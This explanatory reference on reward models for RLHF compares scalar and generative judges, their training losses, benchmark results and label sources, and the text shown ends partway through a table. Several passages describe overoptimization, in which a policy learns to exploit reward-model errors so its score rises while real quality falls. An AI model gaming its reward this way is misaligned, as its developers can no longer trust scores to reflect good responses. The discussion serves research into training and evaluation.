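# Scalar and generative reward models, and the limits of human preference labels

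## How human preferences become a reward for training

A reward model evaluates a language model's responses so that training can favour the better ones. It substitutes for human judges, who are too slow and expensive to consult at every step of training. Its best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. GPT-3 mostly continued whatever text it received, while InstructGPT was trained to follow instructions. In RLHF, people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy (the language model being trained) learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

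Some tasks can be rewarded without human preferences, because a program can run code against tests or compare a sum with the known answer. Many requests can't be checked this way. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of their customer prompts, against about 18% for classification and question answering. A short story about a bear at the beach, for example, has no answer key. People can write example answers for the policy to imitate, and RLHF usually starts that way, but good answers take a long time to write, and qualities such as tone or creativity rarely have one correct form. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than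 to write an ideal one.

A comparison also reflects how much each quality counts, which an answer key would not. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had language models compare pairs of responses both overall and on 87 separate attributes. In one case, 19 of these judges compared two answers about home workouts. All 19 rated answer B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight rated answer A more insightful, yet they split 8 to 11 over which answer was better. Seven human raters showed the same pattern on a small set of 23 cases. So a preference label partly records what the judge noticed and partly the judge's priorities, and a reward model trained on such labels learns both.

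### Collecting the comparisons

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example responses. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these responses, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. The later stages of training start from the resulting model. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each new prompt.

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label for which is better. Ranking K responses produces K(K−1)/2 of these pairs, so four responses yield 6 and nine yield 36. Each response appears in several pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from a prompt together instead. The rankings covered about 33,000 prompts.

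### From comparisons to scores

A label says only that one response beat another. To get a score out of it, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The chance that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

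Training looks for scores that make the observed labels likely. For a pair with chosen response y_c and rejected response y_r, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If a reward model scores two responses 2.0 and 1.0, the gap of 1.0 means it predicts a 73% chance that a judge prefers the higher-scoring response. If the judge's label matches that prediction, the loss is 0.31. If the judge preferred the other response, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together.

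That push is stronger when the label is more surprising. At a gap of 1.0, a label that agrees with the scores widens the gap with a force of 0.27, and a label that contradicts them narrows it with a force of 0.73. These forces are the slopes of the loss. If 73 labelers out of 100 choose the higher-scored response and 27 choose the other, the pushes cancel and the gap stays at 1.0. Under this model, the amount of disagreement between labelers therefore determines how far apart the scores should be.

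Adding 5 to both scores, making them 7.0 and 6.0, doesn't change the gap between them, so the 73% and the loss stay the same. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, and a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted their reward model's scores so that the contractors' own example responses averaged zero. The formula also assumes that one number per response can account for every choice, but the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out that real preferences can be intransitive or depend on context.

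### Training the policy

With a reward model in hand, the policy generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update. The usual objective has two terms:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

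Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model, normally the policy after supervised fine-tuning. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. For a single response, the penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under π and its probability under π_ref. With β at 0.1, a response that is ten times as probable under π as under π_ref loses about 0.23 from its score.

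The penalty is there because the reward model is only a fitted approximation. The reward model was trained on responses from particular models, and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) lists keeping the policy's output close to those responses as one of the penalty's two main purposes. When the output differs more from them, a high score may reflect an error in the reward model rather than a good response, and training will still reinforce it. Overoptimization means training against a reward model to the point where its scores rise while quality by an independent measure falls.

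Overoptimization can also occur without training, when a reward model only selects among responses. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, sampled 32 responses per prompt and used reward models to pick the best of the first K. With a larger K, the sample is more likely to include a correct answer, but also more likely to include a bad answer that the reward model overrates. On MBPP-Plus, a set of programming problems, many of the reward models showed this overoptimization.

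The original method worked despite these problems. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Two later training methods come up repeatedly in the research on reward models, and they need different things from a judge.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each one. PPO estimates the expected reward with a separate network, the value model. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's mean score instead. Each response receives its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation (*Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, 2025). Four responses with scores of 4, 4, 2 and 2 receive +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the policy shifts towards the first two. Adding 5 to every score would not change these values. The scores can come from a reward model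 or from a fixed rule such as a unit test.

Online DPO builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces the score r with β log(π/π_ref), so lowering the loss makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. Standard DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, often generated by another model, which resemble the policy's outputs less and less as training continues. Online DPO repeatedly samples new responses from the current policy, has a judge label them, and applies the DPO loss. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a reward model scores all the responses to a prompt, and the highest and lowest become the pair. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) uses a language model that labels pairs directly. Both methods work because the DPO loss requires only a label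 for which response is better, whereas GRPO requires a numerical score for every response.

### One language model, three kinds of judge

The same pretrained language model can become any of the three kinds of judge that this reference compares. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) built all three from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Generative Reward Models*.

A scalar reward model is made by replacing a language model's final layer, which turns its internal state into next-word probabilities, with a much smaller linear layer that outputs a score. The model takes the prompt and one response as input. Its last hidden state is a list of a few thousand numbers representing the whole text. The new layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the score. The model does this in a single pass, without generating any text. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss usually adjusts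 the whole network along with the new layer. Many papers call this type of reward model "discriminative".

An answer-only judge keeps the language model's original output layer. Its input contains the user's prompt, both responses and an instruction to say which is better. Its verdict is the next token, A or B, and the probabilities the model assigns to those two tokens directly give a preference probability. Training is ordinary next-token prediction, with the correct letter as the target.

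A reasoning judge gets much the same input but writes out an analysis before giving the letter. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reprints a well-known prompt for such a judge, with instructions to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, ignore the length and order of the responses, and give a short explanation before the verdict. Because the analysis can come out differently each time, one can sample several and take a vote, as Mahan and colleagues did with 32.

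Both judges that answer in text are generative reward models, though papers use the term inconsistently. Mahan and colleagues call the answer-only version "GenRM" and the reasoning version "CoT-GenRM" (for chain of thought). Wu's (2025) survey, *Sailing by the Stars*, describes generative reward models as ones that write critiques, which would exclude the answer-only judge.

Reward models also differ in whether they judge pointwise, giving each response its own score, or pairwise, picking between two responses. Scalar models are mostly pointwise and generative judges mostly pairwise, but neither has to be. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that take in a pair of responses and generate no text, and a generative judge can rate a single response on its own. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested generative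 models both by having them choose among four responses and by having them rate each one separately, and reported the better result for each model. Comparisons of scalar and generative models are worth checking for this difference, since the two may also differ in whether they judged the responses side by side.

A pairwise verdict can still supply the number that reinforcement learning needs. Mahan and colleagues show how to get it by comparing the policy's response with a fixed reference response and taking the logarithm of the odds that the policy's response wins. A 73% chance of winning gives log(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0, which is the score gap from the worked example.

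### What the benchmarks measure

Running RLHF once for every candidate reward model is expensive, so researchers mostly test the judge by itself. Five benchmarks matter for what follows.

- *RewardBench* (2024) checks whether a reward model ranks the chosen response above the rejected one in chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. RewardBench 2, its successor, mostly asks for the one right response among four, which lowers the score for pure guessing from 50% to 25%.
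- RM-Bench, by Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), tests sensitivity to small errors and resistance to style. In their example a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong one.
- Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, collected 350 pairs of responses to hard questions, one objectively correct and one subtly wrong, both from the same model. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and a verdict that flips with the order counts as an error.
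- Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the benchmark of Frick and colleagues, measures agreement with 16,038 human votes and the ability to pick out verifiably correct answers. The team then ran RLHF with a selection of reward models to see which of these measurements predicted how much people liked the resulting policies.

Much of this testing uses questions with checkable answers, because testers can then be sure when the judge is wrong. But reward models are most needed where answers can't be checked. A high score on JudgeBench is decent evidence that a judge can spot a faulty proof, but weaker evidence that it can pick the better of two short stories.

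### Which judge, and whose labels

Two choices remain open for anyone who builds a reward model, and the rest of this reference is about them.

A judge can output a number from a single pass, a bare verdict, or a verdict with reasoning. In the early 2024 Interconnects post *Why reward models are key for alignment*, Lambert worried about training against a judge with no scalar output, because a graded score gives the policy a measure of how much better one response is than another. He still expected generative reward models to become just as good or better in the long run.

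Preference labels also depend on who or what produces them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned InstructGPT with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than with human values in general. A language model can produce labels far more cheaply, but its labels also reflect particular priorities, as the split over the workout answers illustrates.

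The form of a reward model and the source of its labels are separate choices, since a scalar model can learn from AI labels and a generative judge can learn from human ones. People often confuse the two because using a prompted language model as the judge changes both at once. If an experiment replaces a scalar model trained on human labels with a prompted judge that had no such training, you can't tell from the result alone whether the form or the labels made the difference.

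## The case for scalar reward models

Many scalar reward models from 2024 were easy to mislead. In RM-Bench's hard setting, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, a 27-billion-parameter model from the company Skywork AI picked the right answer only 42.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing. One explanation is that a single number can't represent what makes an answer good. Supporters of scalar models blame the training data instead. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Skywork AI, makes the most developed version of this argument.

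Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 best models on RewardBench shared a base model or had learned from very similar data. Other teams had changed the loss function, but among the models built on Gemma-2-27B, none of these variants matched the plain version's average score. Liu and colleagues don't claim that this holds for other model families. Combining public datasets didn't help either. They trained a reward model in the same way on each of 39 public preference datasets, and the best of these models averaged 69.4 over seven benchmarks. A model trained on all the datasets together averaged 68.9.

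So they kept the ordinary scalar form and the Bradley-Terry loss, and replaced the data. One comparison in their paper comes close to isolating the effect of the new data. Their scalar model built on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 averages 74.0, while another team's scalar model built on the same base averages about 66, though that team also used a somewhat different training method.

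### Why a bare score is convenient

Scalar models also have practical advantages, whatever their accuracy, and the first is speed. A language model can read a finished response in one pass because it can process all the tokens in parallel, but writing a critique takes a further pass for every token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that scalar scoring takes considerably less computation than generating text. This is an advantage over reasoning judges in particular, since an answer-only judge also needs just one pass.

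A scalar model doesn't sample anything, so it gives the same text the same score every time, while a reasoning judge can reach different verdicts on the same pair. J1-Llama-8B, a judge trained to reason before its verdict, scores 59.2 on the part of PPE with verifiable answers, and 61.9 when it takes a majority vote over 32 attempts, so some of its single verdicts must be noise. The order of two responses also can't affect a pointwise scalar model, because it scores each one separately. But if a scalar model overrates a response, it will do so every time, so repeating the judgement won't help, and the policy can learn to exploit the error.

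Scalar reward models also give graded scores, whose value for reinforcement learning Lambert stressed in Interconnects. If a judge rates four responses on a scale from 1 to 10 and gives each a 7, GRPO assigns all four an advantage of zero, and the policy learns nothing from them. A scalar model might score the same four responses 2.1, 1.9, 1.6 and 1.2, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1.18, +0.59, −0.29 and −1.47.

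The finer scale helps only if the differences in score reflect real differences in quality. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it would turn scores of 1.53, 1.52, 1.51 and 1.50 into values from +1.34 to −1.34, even if the gaps were pure noise. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) adds that the arbitrary shift in Bradley-Terry scores may differ from prompt to prompt, so the scores are comparable only within a prompt. This is not a problem for GRPO, which only compares scores within a prompt.

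Finally, a scalar model returns a score without a prompt that explains the task or a program that finds the verdict in its output. A generative judge needs both, and the program can fail if the judge ignores the requested format. Lambert thought the simpler setup would also make scalar models easier to audit, because a researcher can write two texts that differ in one respect, such as the viewpoint they express, and see which gets the higher score.

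### What better data achieved

Skywork-Reward-V2, released in July 2025, is a series of eight scalar models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, built on Llama and Qwen3 base models. They learned only from the Bradley-Terry loss on 26 million preference pairs, which people and language models had curated together. The best of them, built on Llama-3.1-8B, averages 85.8 over seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model was a scalar model with 70 billion parameters, and it averages 73.8. (An experimental version, which also learned from discarded pairs with their labels reversed, reaches 88.6.)

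Six of the seven scores come from RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and the two halves of PPE. The seventh comes from RMB, which covers 49 kinds of task and uses GPT-4 labels that people checked. The table compares the two 8-billion-parameter models with the highest score of any generative judge in the paper. EvalPlanner, J1 and RM-R1 are models trained to reason about responses. LMUnit checks responses against written criteria, and GPT-4o and o3-mini are general OpenAI models used as judges.

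| Benchmark | V2 on Llama-3.1-8B | V2 on Qwen3-8B | Highest generative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 96.4 | 93.7 | 93.9 (EvalPlanner, 70B) |
| RewardBench 2 | 84.1 | 78.2 | 82.1 (LMUnit, 72B) |
| PPE, human votes | 77.3 | 70.6 | 67.7 (GPT-4o) |
| PPE, verifiable answers | 83.4 | 75.1 | 73.7 (J1, 70B, 32 votes) |
| RMB | 86.4 | 81.2 | 73.8 (GPT-4o) |
| RM-Bench | 92.8 | 82.6 | 83.9 (RM-R1, 32B) |
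| JudgeBench | 80.0 | 73.4 | 86.2 (o3-mini, high effort) |

The Llama version has the highest score on every benchmark except JudgeBench. It scores 86.5 in RM-Bench's hard setting, where the 2024 model scored 42.1. Both are scalar models, so the scalar form can't explain why style misled the older one so easily.

The two JudgeBench averages hide differences between categories. The scalar model beats o3-mini on knowledge questions, 76.6 to 67.5, and narrowly on mathematics, 89.3 to 87.5. It loses on reasoning, 75.5 to 89.8, and on coding, 78.6 to 100. This may be because one pass is enough to recall a fact but often not to trace what a program does, though the mathematics score doesn't fit that explanation very well.

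The model has continued to score well in later comparisons. It led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard in March 2026, according to *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of biases in reward models. *Skill-RM* (2026) also places it near the top on average, although RationaleRM, a generative model, beats it on JudgeBench with a score of 82.0. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) compares a Skywork scalar model with a judge that applies written criteria. The scalar model scores higher on average over three benchmarks, 90.3 to 87.2, and much higher on safety. But it scores 17.8 points lower on precise instruction following, which tests whether a response obeys the exact instructions in the prompt.

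### How much of this is due to the data

Liu and colleagues varied the data but kept the scalar form fixed, so their results are good evidence that poor data held earlier scalar models back. To show that the form doesn't matter, they would also have had to train a generative judge on the same 26 million pairs, and the paper has no such model. The generative judges in the table learned from other data, and most have scores on only some of the seven benchmarks. Only GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have scores on all of them, averaging 70.4 and 70.8, and newer models have long since overtaken both.

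*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), however, surveys comparisons that hold the base model fixed and concludes that generative models typically do better in some reasoning settings, especially when picking the best of several responses. Model size may also matter. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) finds that scalar models are ahead at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gain little from growing to 70 billion, while generative models improve a lot between 7 and 32 billion. Skywork-Reward-V2 stops at 8 billion, the size at which scalar models compare best with generative ones in that paper.

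The base model also makes a large difference. The Llama and Qwen3 versions are about the same size and were trained on the same data with the same loss, but they average 85.8 and 79.3. A version built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 falls in between, at 82.8. On four of the seven benchmarks, at least one generative judge beats the Qwen3 version. Llama has no such advantage among the smaller models, where the 3-billion-parameter Llama version averages 77.1 and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 version averages 77.8. It isn't clear why the Llama-3.1-8B version scores higher. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) suggests that the base model may already lean towards the answers that the benchmarks reward.

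Another possibility is that the training data contained some of the test questions. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that Skywork had to remove 4,957 pairs from an earlier dataset because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts. The cleaned dataset became the starting point for V2. The overlap doesn't seem to have inflated the earlier results, since the older 8-billion-parameter model scored 92.5 on RewardBench before the cleaning and 93.1 after.

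For V2, Liu and colleagues removed every training example that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. They then searched both prompts and responses for shared runs of 5 to 13 words and had a language model sort the matches. None proved to be real contamination. This kind of search finds copied text, but it can miss a paraphrased question, and it doesn't address data that come from the same source as the test. The human votes in PPE come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, and other votes from that site are public. Of the 39 models each trained on one public dataset, the one trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes did best on PPE's human votes, scoring 69.4, although its overall average was only 61.7. So a reward model can gain on a benchmark by training on similar data, even if none of the benchmark's questions were in that data.

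Two further tests are independent of the public reward-model benchmarks. On a private set of human judgements, the Llama version agreed with people 81.2% of the time and GPT-4o 74.3%. The team also used several scalar models to train a policy that began at an average of 33.2 on four chat benchmarks. Training against the new model raised this average to 40.9, while Skywork's 2024 27-billion-parameter model raised it to 34.4 and its 8-billion-parameter model from the same year lowered it to 31.6. Better data therefore does improve scalar models, but these policy results again compare them only with each other.

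### Pre-training without preference labels

If data are the bottleneck, it would help if scalar models could learn from something more plentiful than preference labels. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, propose a way to do this called policy discriminative learning (POLAR). It starts from a known property of the RLHF objective. For any reward r, the policy π* that maximizes the reward minus the KL penalty satisfies

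$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where the last term depends only on the prompt. A reward function therefore describes how the ideal policy differs from the starting one. Dou and colleagues infer that a reward model can learn something useful by telling policies apart, before anyone has said which policy is better.

For pre-training, the researchers take the beginning of an ordinary text. One language model continues it twice, and a different language model continues it once. The reward model reads the beginning and one of the first model's continuations as a reference, then scores a candidate continuation. The Bradley-Terry loss trains it to score the first model's other continuation above the second model's. Nobody has to label anything, because the researchers already know which model wrote each continuation. They used 184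 language models and checkpoints. They trained the larger of their two reward models, which has 7 billion parameters, on 3.6 trillion tokens.

After pre-training alone, the smaller version of the reward model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted human preferences with 66.3% accuracy, about the same as a simple measure of text similarity (65.5%). A second stage therefore trains the model on human preferences, using 150,000 prompts, each with three responses that people have ranked. The best response becomes the reference, and the model learns to score the second above the third. This raised the accuracy to 74.0%.

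POLAR needs a reference answer whenever it scores anything. In one example from the paper, the question is how many r's are in "strawberry", and the reference is a single sentence with the correct answer, 3. A short paraphrase of the reference scores −1.3, a response that spells out the word, counts correctly and answers 3 scores −6.5, and a short wrong answer scores −9.5. The order is right, but the correct response with working scores closer to the wrong answer than to the paraphrase, so the score still largely measures resemblance to the reference.

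Dou and colleagues trained the same policy against several reward models and averaged its results over 20 benchmarks. The policy started at 56.5. An ordinary scalar model trained on the same human rankings brought it to 59.7. Giving the reward model a reference answer brought it to 60.8, and adding POLAR pre-training brought it to 63.2, so pre-training accounts for 2.4 of the 6.7 points gained. Training the policy to imitate the reference answers left it at 56.4, so the references alone don't explain the gain.

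POLAR's gains in predicting preferences are very uneven. On science and technology questions, accuracy rose from 54.8% for the best earlier model to 81.0% for the larger POLAR model. But across all tasks, the smaller POLAR model scored 74.0%, only slightly above the 72.4% of Skywork's 2024 model with 27 billion parameters. The reward models POLAR was compared with were all scalar too. POLAR's pre-training loss did fall predictably with model size, by about 3% for each doubling in tests with models of up to 1 billion parameters.

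Other projects replace annotators with signals that people already produce. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained scalar models on 15 million pairs of forum answers, using readers' votes as labels. With more data, the models got steadily better at spotting deliberately flawed responses, and the larger ones also improved on questions with known answers. The models showed no such trend on subjective preferences, which is discouraging because these are the cases where a program can't check the answer. Wang and colleagues suspect the tests are partly responsible, because some favour longer or richer answers, while the models became more neutral about style.

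*WildReward* (2026) extracts feedback from users' conversations with chatbots, and its models with 4 and 8 billion parameters match or beat conventional reward models. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains models to score each step of a solution without step labels or known answers, and finds them competitive with models trained on expert annotations. For systems that handle both images and text, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) obtains a reward from a linear probe, a small layer that reads a model's internal state. It uses labels from automatic verifiers instead of annotators, but it still relies on a labelled benchmark to choose which of the model's layers to read.

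### What supporters concede

A scalar reward model gives a score without explaining it. Lambert gave a public reward model a sentence one word at a time, and it scored "I love to walk the dog, what do you" at 2.38 but the finished question, ending in "like?", at 1.30. To find out why the unfinished version scored higher, a researcher would have to vary the text and see how the score changes. Some scalar models are a little more informative. ArmoRM, for example, predicts 19 separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and combines them into one. The separate scores show which quality lowered the total, but not which sentence was responsible.

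Liu and colleagues also concede that one reward model may not capture the range of human preferences and may favour certain kinds of response. They describe LMUnit's approach of checking a response against written criteria as much more robust than scalar classifiers, even though their own model has the higher average on RewardBench 2. LMUnit does better on that benchmark's test of ties, where several answers are equally good and a model shouldn't strongly prefer one. Its two versions score 90.6 and 90.1, against 81.2 for the Llama version of V2.

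One response is to give the scalar model reasoning as input. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), a second component generates reasoning before the scalar model produces the score, and it learns to generate whatever helps that score match the human ranking. The combination clearly outperforms scalar and generative models on their own. But it has to generate text, so it no longer scores a response in a single pass. And because training selects the reasoning for its effect on the score, the reasoning may not show a person why a response scored badly.

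## The case for generative reward models

A language model can follow instructions, work through a problem and explain an answer before anyone trains it to judge. Supporters of generative reward models argue that a scalar layer wastes these abilities. *Generative Verifiers* (2024), a paper on models that check solutions, gives this as its main argument for having such models generate their verdicts as text.

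A scalar reward model keeps nearly all of the original network, and so probably most of what the network learned, but it can't write something down and use it in the next step. Suppose a response says that a 15% tip on $46.80 is $7.20. A generative reward model can work out the correct figure, $7.02, and then compare the two, while a scalar model has to detect the error in a single pass. Generative reward models are also easier to redirect. A person can add to the instructions that the reader is a child or that length doesn't matter, whereas a scalar model's training has already fixed what its score rewards.

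Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, go further and treat judging as a reasoning task. In their view, a judge has to work out which qualities matter for a particular request, weigh them against each other and predict the consequences of each answer. They also concede that earlier generative judges often reasoned superficially and generally did worse than scalar models. The case for generative reward models therefore depends on whether training can make the reasoning useful.

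### Training a judge to answer A or B

An answer-only judge is the simplest to train, because it needs only the preference labels. When Mahan and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with no further training, for only the letter of the better response, it was right on 52.25% of pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, barely better than guessing. Training on the dataset's labels raised this to between 73% and 74%, about the same as a scalar model.

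The probability of the verdict can serve directly as the reward. In *Generative Verifiers*, the model reads a problem and a solution, and its probability of answering "Yes, this is correct" becomes the solution's score. A solution with a probability of 0.95 ranks above one with 0.55, although the model would answer "Yes" to both. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) does the same for pairs, comparing each response with a reference response written by a language model. Judges often favour a response because of its position, so *GRAM* averages the probabilities from both orders. If the judge prefers a response with probability 0.80 when it comes first and 0.64 when it comes second, the reward is 0.72.

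GRAM also adds a stage of training that needs no preference labels. The model reads a prompt x and learns to write two different responses to it, one after the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} = -\log \pi\big([y_a, y_b] \mid x\big).$$

Wang and colleagues train a generative reward model in two stages. The first stage uses pairs of responses without preference labels, so a language model can supply as many pairs as the training needs. They reason that a model that has learned how answers to a prompt vary needs fewer labels to learn which ones people prefer. In the second stage, the model learns from labelled pairs to output A or B to indicate the preferred response.

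This second stage uses label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. With a smoothing factor ε of 0.1, a label of A counts as 90% A and 10% B. If z_A and z_B are the model's raw scores for the two letters, before it converts them to probabilities, and the label is A, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(z_A - z_B) + \varepsilon\,(z_A - z_B).$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps falling as the gap widens. The second term penalizes a wider gap. With ε at 0.1, the total loss is lowest at a gap of log 9, or about 2.2, where the judge gives A a probability of 90%. An answer-only judge therefore learns from almost the same loss as a scalar model. The remaining difference is that a pointwise scalar model computes each score from one response, while the judge computes both scores from a text that contains both responses, so its preferences need not fit on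 a single scale.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the full method scored 5.1 points higher on RewardBench than an answer-only judge trained on the same preference dataset. In the first stage, the team simulated unlabelled data by ignoring an existing dataset's labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much a far larger supply of unlabelled responses would add.

### Learning from the judge's own reasoning

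A reasoning judge is harder to train, because a preference label records which response won but not why. In October 2024, Mahan and colleagues had the judge produce its own training examples, using a technique from the earlier Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR). The judge writes reasoning and a verdict for each labelled pair. STaR-SFT trains the judge to imitate only the reasoning that led to the right verdict. STaR-DPO also uses the reasoning that led to the wrong verdict, and applies the DPO loss to make the successful reasoning more probable relative to the failed reasoning.

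Training the judge on its failures as well as its successes made it more accurate. When it reasoned before answering, the judge was right on 67.75% of UltraFeedback pairs before training, 67.4% after STaR-SFT, and 73.9% after STaR-DPO. STaR-SFT likely didn't help because it trains the model only on text it could already write and never shows it what to avoid.

In one example, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer names a dolphin and a shark, and the other names sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge describes the longer list as potentially more helpful. The STaR-DPO judge first criticizes the short answer for lacking detail, then writes that the user asked for two species and chooses the short answer.

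If the judge never reaches the right verdict on a pair, there is no successful reasoning to keep. One remedy is to give the right verdict to a model, possibly a stronger one, and ask it to write reasoning that leads to that verdict. Mahan and colleagues call this post-rationalization. But because the model has been given the verdict, it may write something that looks like an evaluation without actually comparing the two responses.

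### Rewarding correct verdicts

From 2025, researchers increasingly trained judges with reinforcement learning, treating the judge as the policy. The judge samples several judgements of the same pair of responses and receives a reward for each correct verdict, and training makes the reasoning behind the correct verdicts more likely. The current version of the judge generates this reasoning, so the training examples change as it improves.

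For RM-R1, Chen and colleagues first trained the judge on about 8,700 examples of good reasoning, written by strong models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet after they were told which response had won. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The judge is also instructed to classify each request as ordinary chat or as a reasoning task, such as mathematics or coding. For chat, it writes weighted criteria and applies them. For reasoning tasks, it solves the problem itself before it looks for errors in the responses.

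The team added these parts one at a time to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The untrained model scored 85.8 on RewardBench, and reinforcement learning alone brought it to 89.5. Adding written criteria raised the score to 90.1, classifying the request raised it to 90.8, and the initial examples raised it to 91.4. Reinforcement learning alone produced 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained, though Chen and colleagues conclude that it is not enough by itself.

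The RM-R1 paper compares its reward model with the same model trained on the same preference data to output only the verdict. This answer-only version averaged 77.4 over three benchmarks, or 77.8 when first trained on the examples of reasoning, against 81.2 for RM-R1. Most of the advantage comes from RMB, where RM-R1 leads the version trained without those examples by 7.1 points. On RewardBench it leads by only 0.5.

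In one RM-R1 case study, the models compared two answers to a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained by reinforcement learning alone chose a bare list of eleven symptoms for being comprehensive and clearly organized. RM-R1 gave accuracy the most weight (40%) and chose the other answer, marking two of the listed symptoms, certain skin lesions and vision loss, as atypical of the disease. RM-R1's criteria are clearly better, but marking vision loss as atypical is doubtful because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina.

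*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge by reinforcement learning without any human preference labels. It uses 22,000 pairs of responses, constructed so that the better response is known. For 17,000 requests from real users, a language model writes a distorted version of the request and answers that instead, so the losing response doesn't quite address the original request. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the losing response has a wrong final answer. The judge sees every pair in both orders and gets an additional reward if it is right both times.

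An earlier judge, EvalPlanner, learned from the same pairs through DPO, so comparing it with J1 gives some idea of what online reinforcement learning adds. At 8 billion parameters, J1 scores 42.0 on JudgeBench and EvalPlanner 30.2. At 70 billion, J1 leads 60.0 to 56.6 on JudgeBench but trails slightly on RewardBench, 93.3 to 93.8.

J1 also has a pointwise version, which rates one response at a time from 0 to 10. Its training data show which of two responses is better but include no ratings. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore have it rate the two responses separately and reward it if the better one gets the higher rating.

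### DeepSeek-GRM: principles, critiques and scores

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the most elaborate of these designs, DeepSeek-GRM. It was published in April 2025, a month before RM-R1 and J1. The judge reads a prompt and any number of responses, writes principles that suit the case, critiques the responses against those principles, and gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10. Because every response gets its own score, the same format works for one response, a pair or a larger group.

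The design came out of a small experiment on whether principles help. The researchers had GPT-4o write principles and score responses with them, then kept only the principles that had led to the correct result. Two models judged responses with no principles, with principles they had written themselves, and with these filtered ones. The tests were the harder chat questions in RewardBench and the IFEval part of PPE, which checks whether responses obey exact instructions.

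| Judge | Principles | Harder chat | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | Filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
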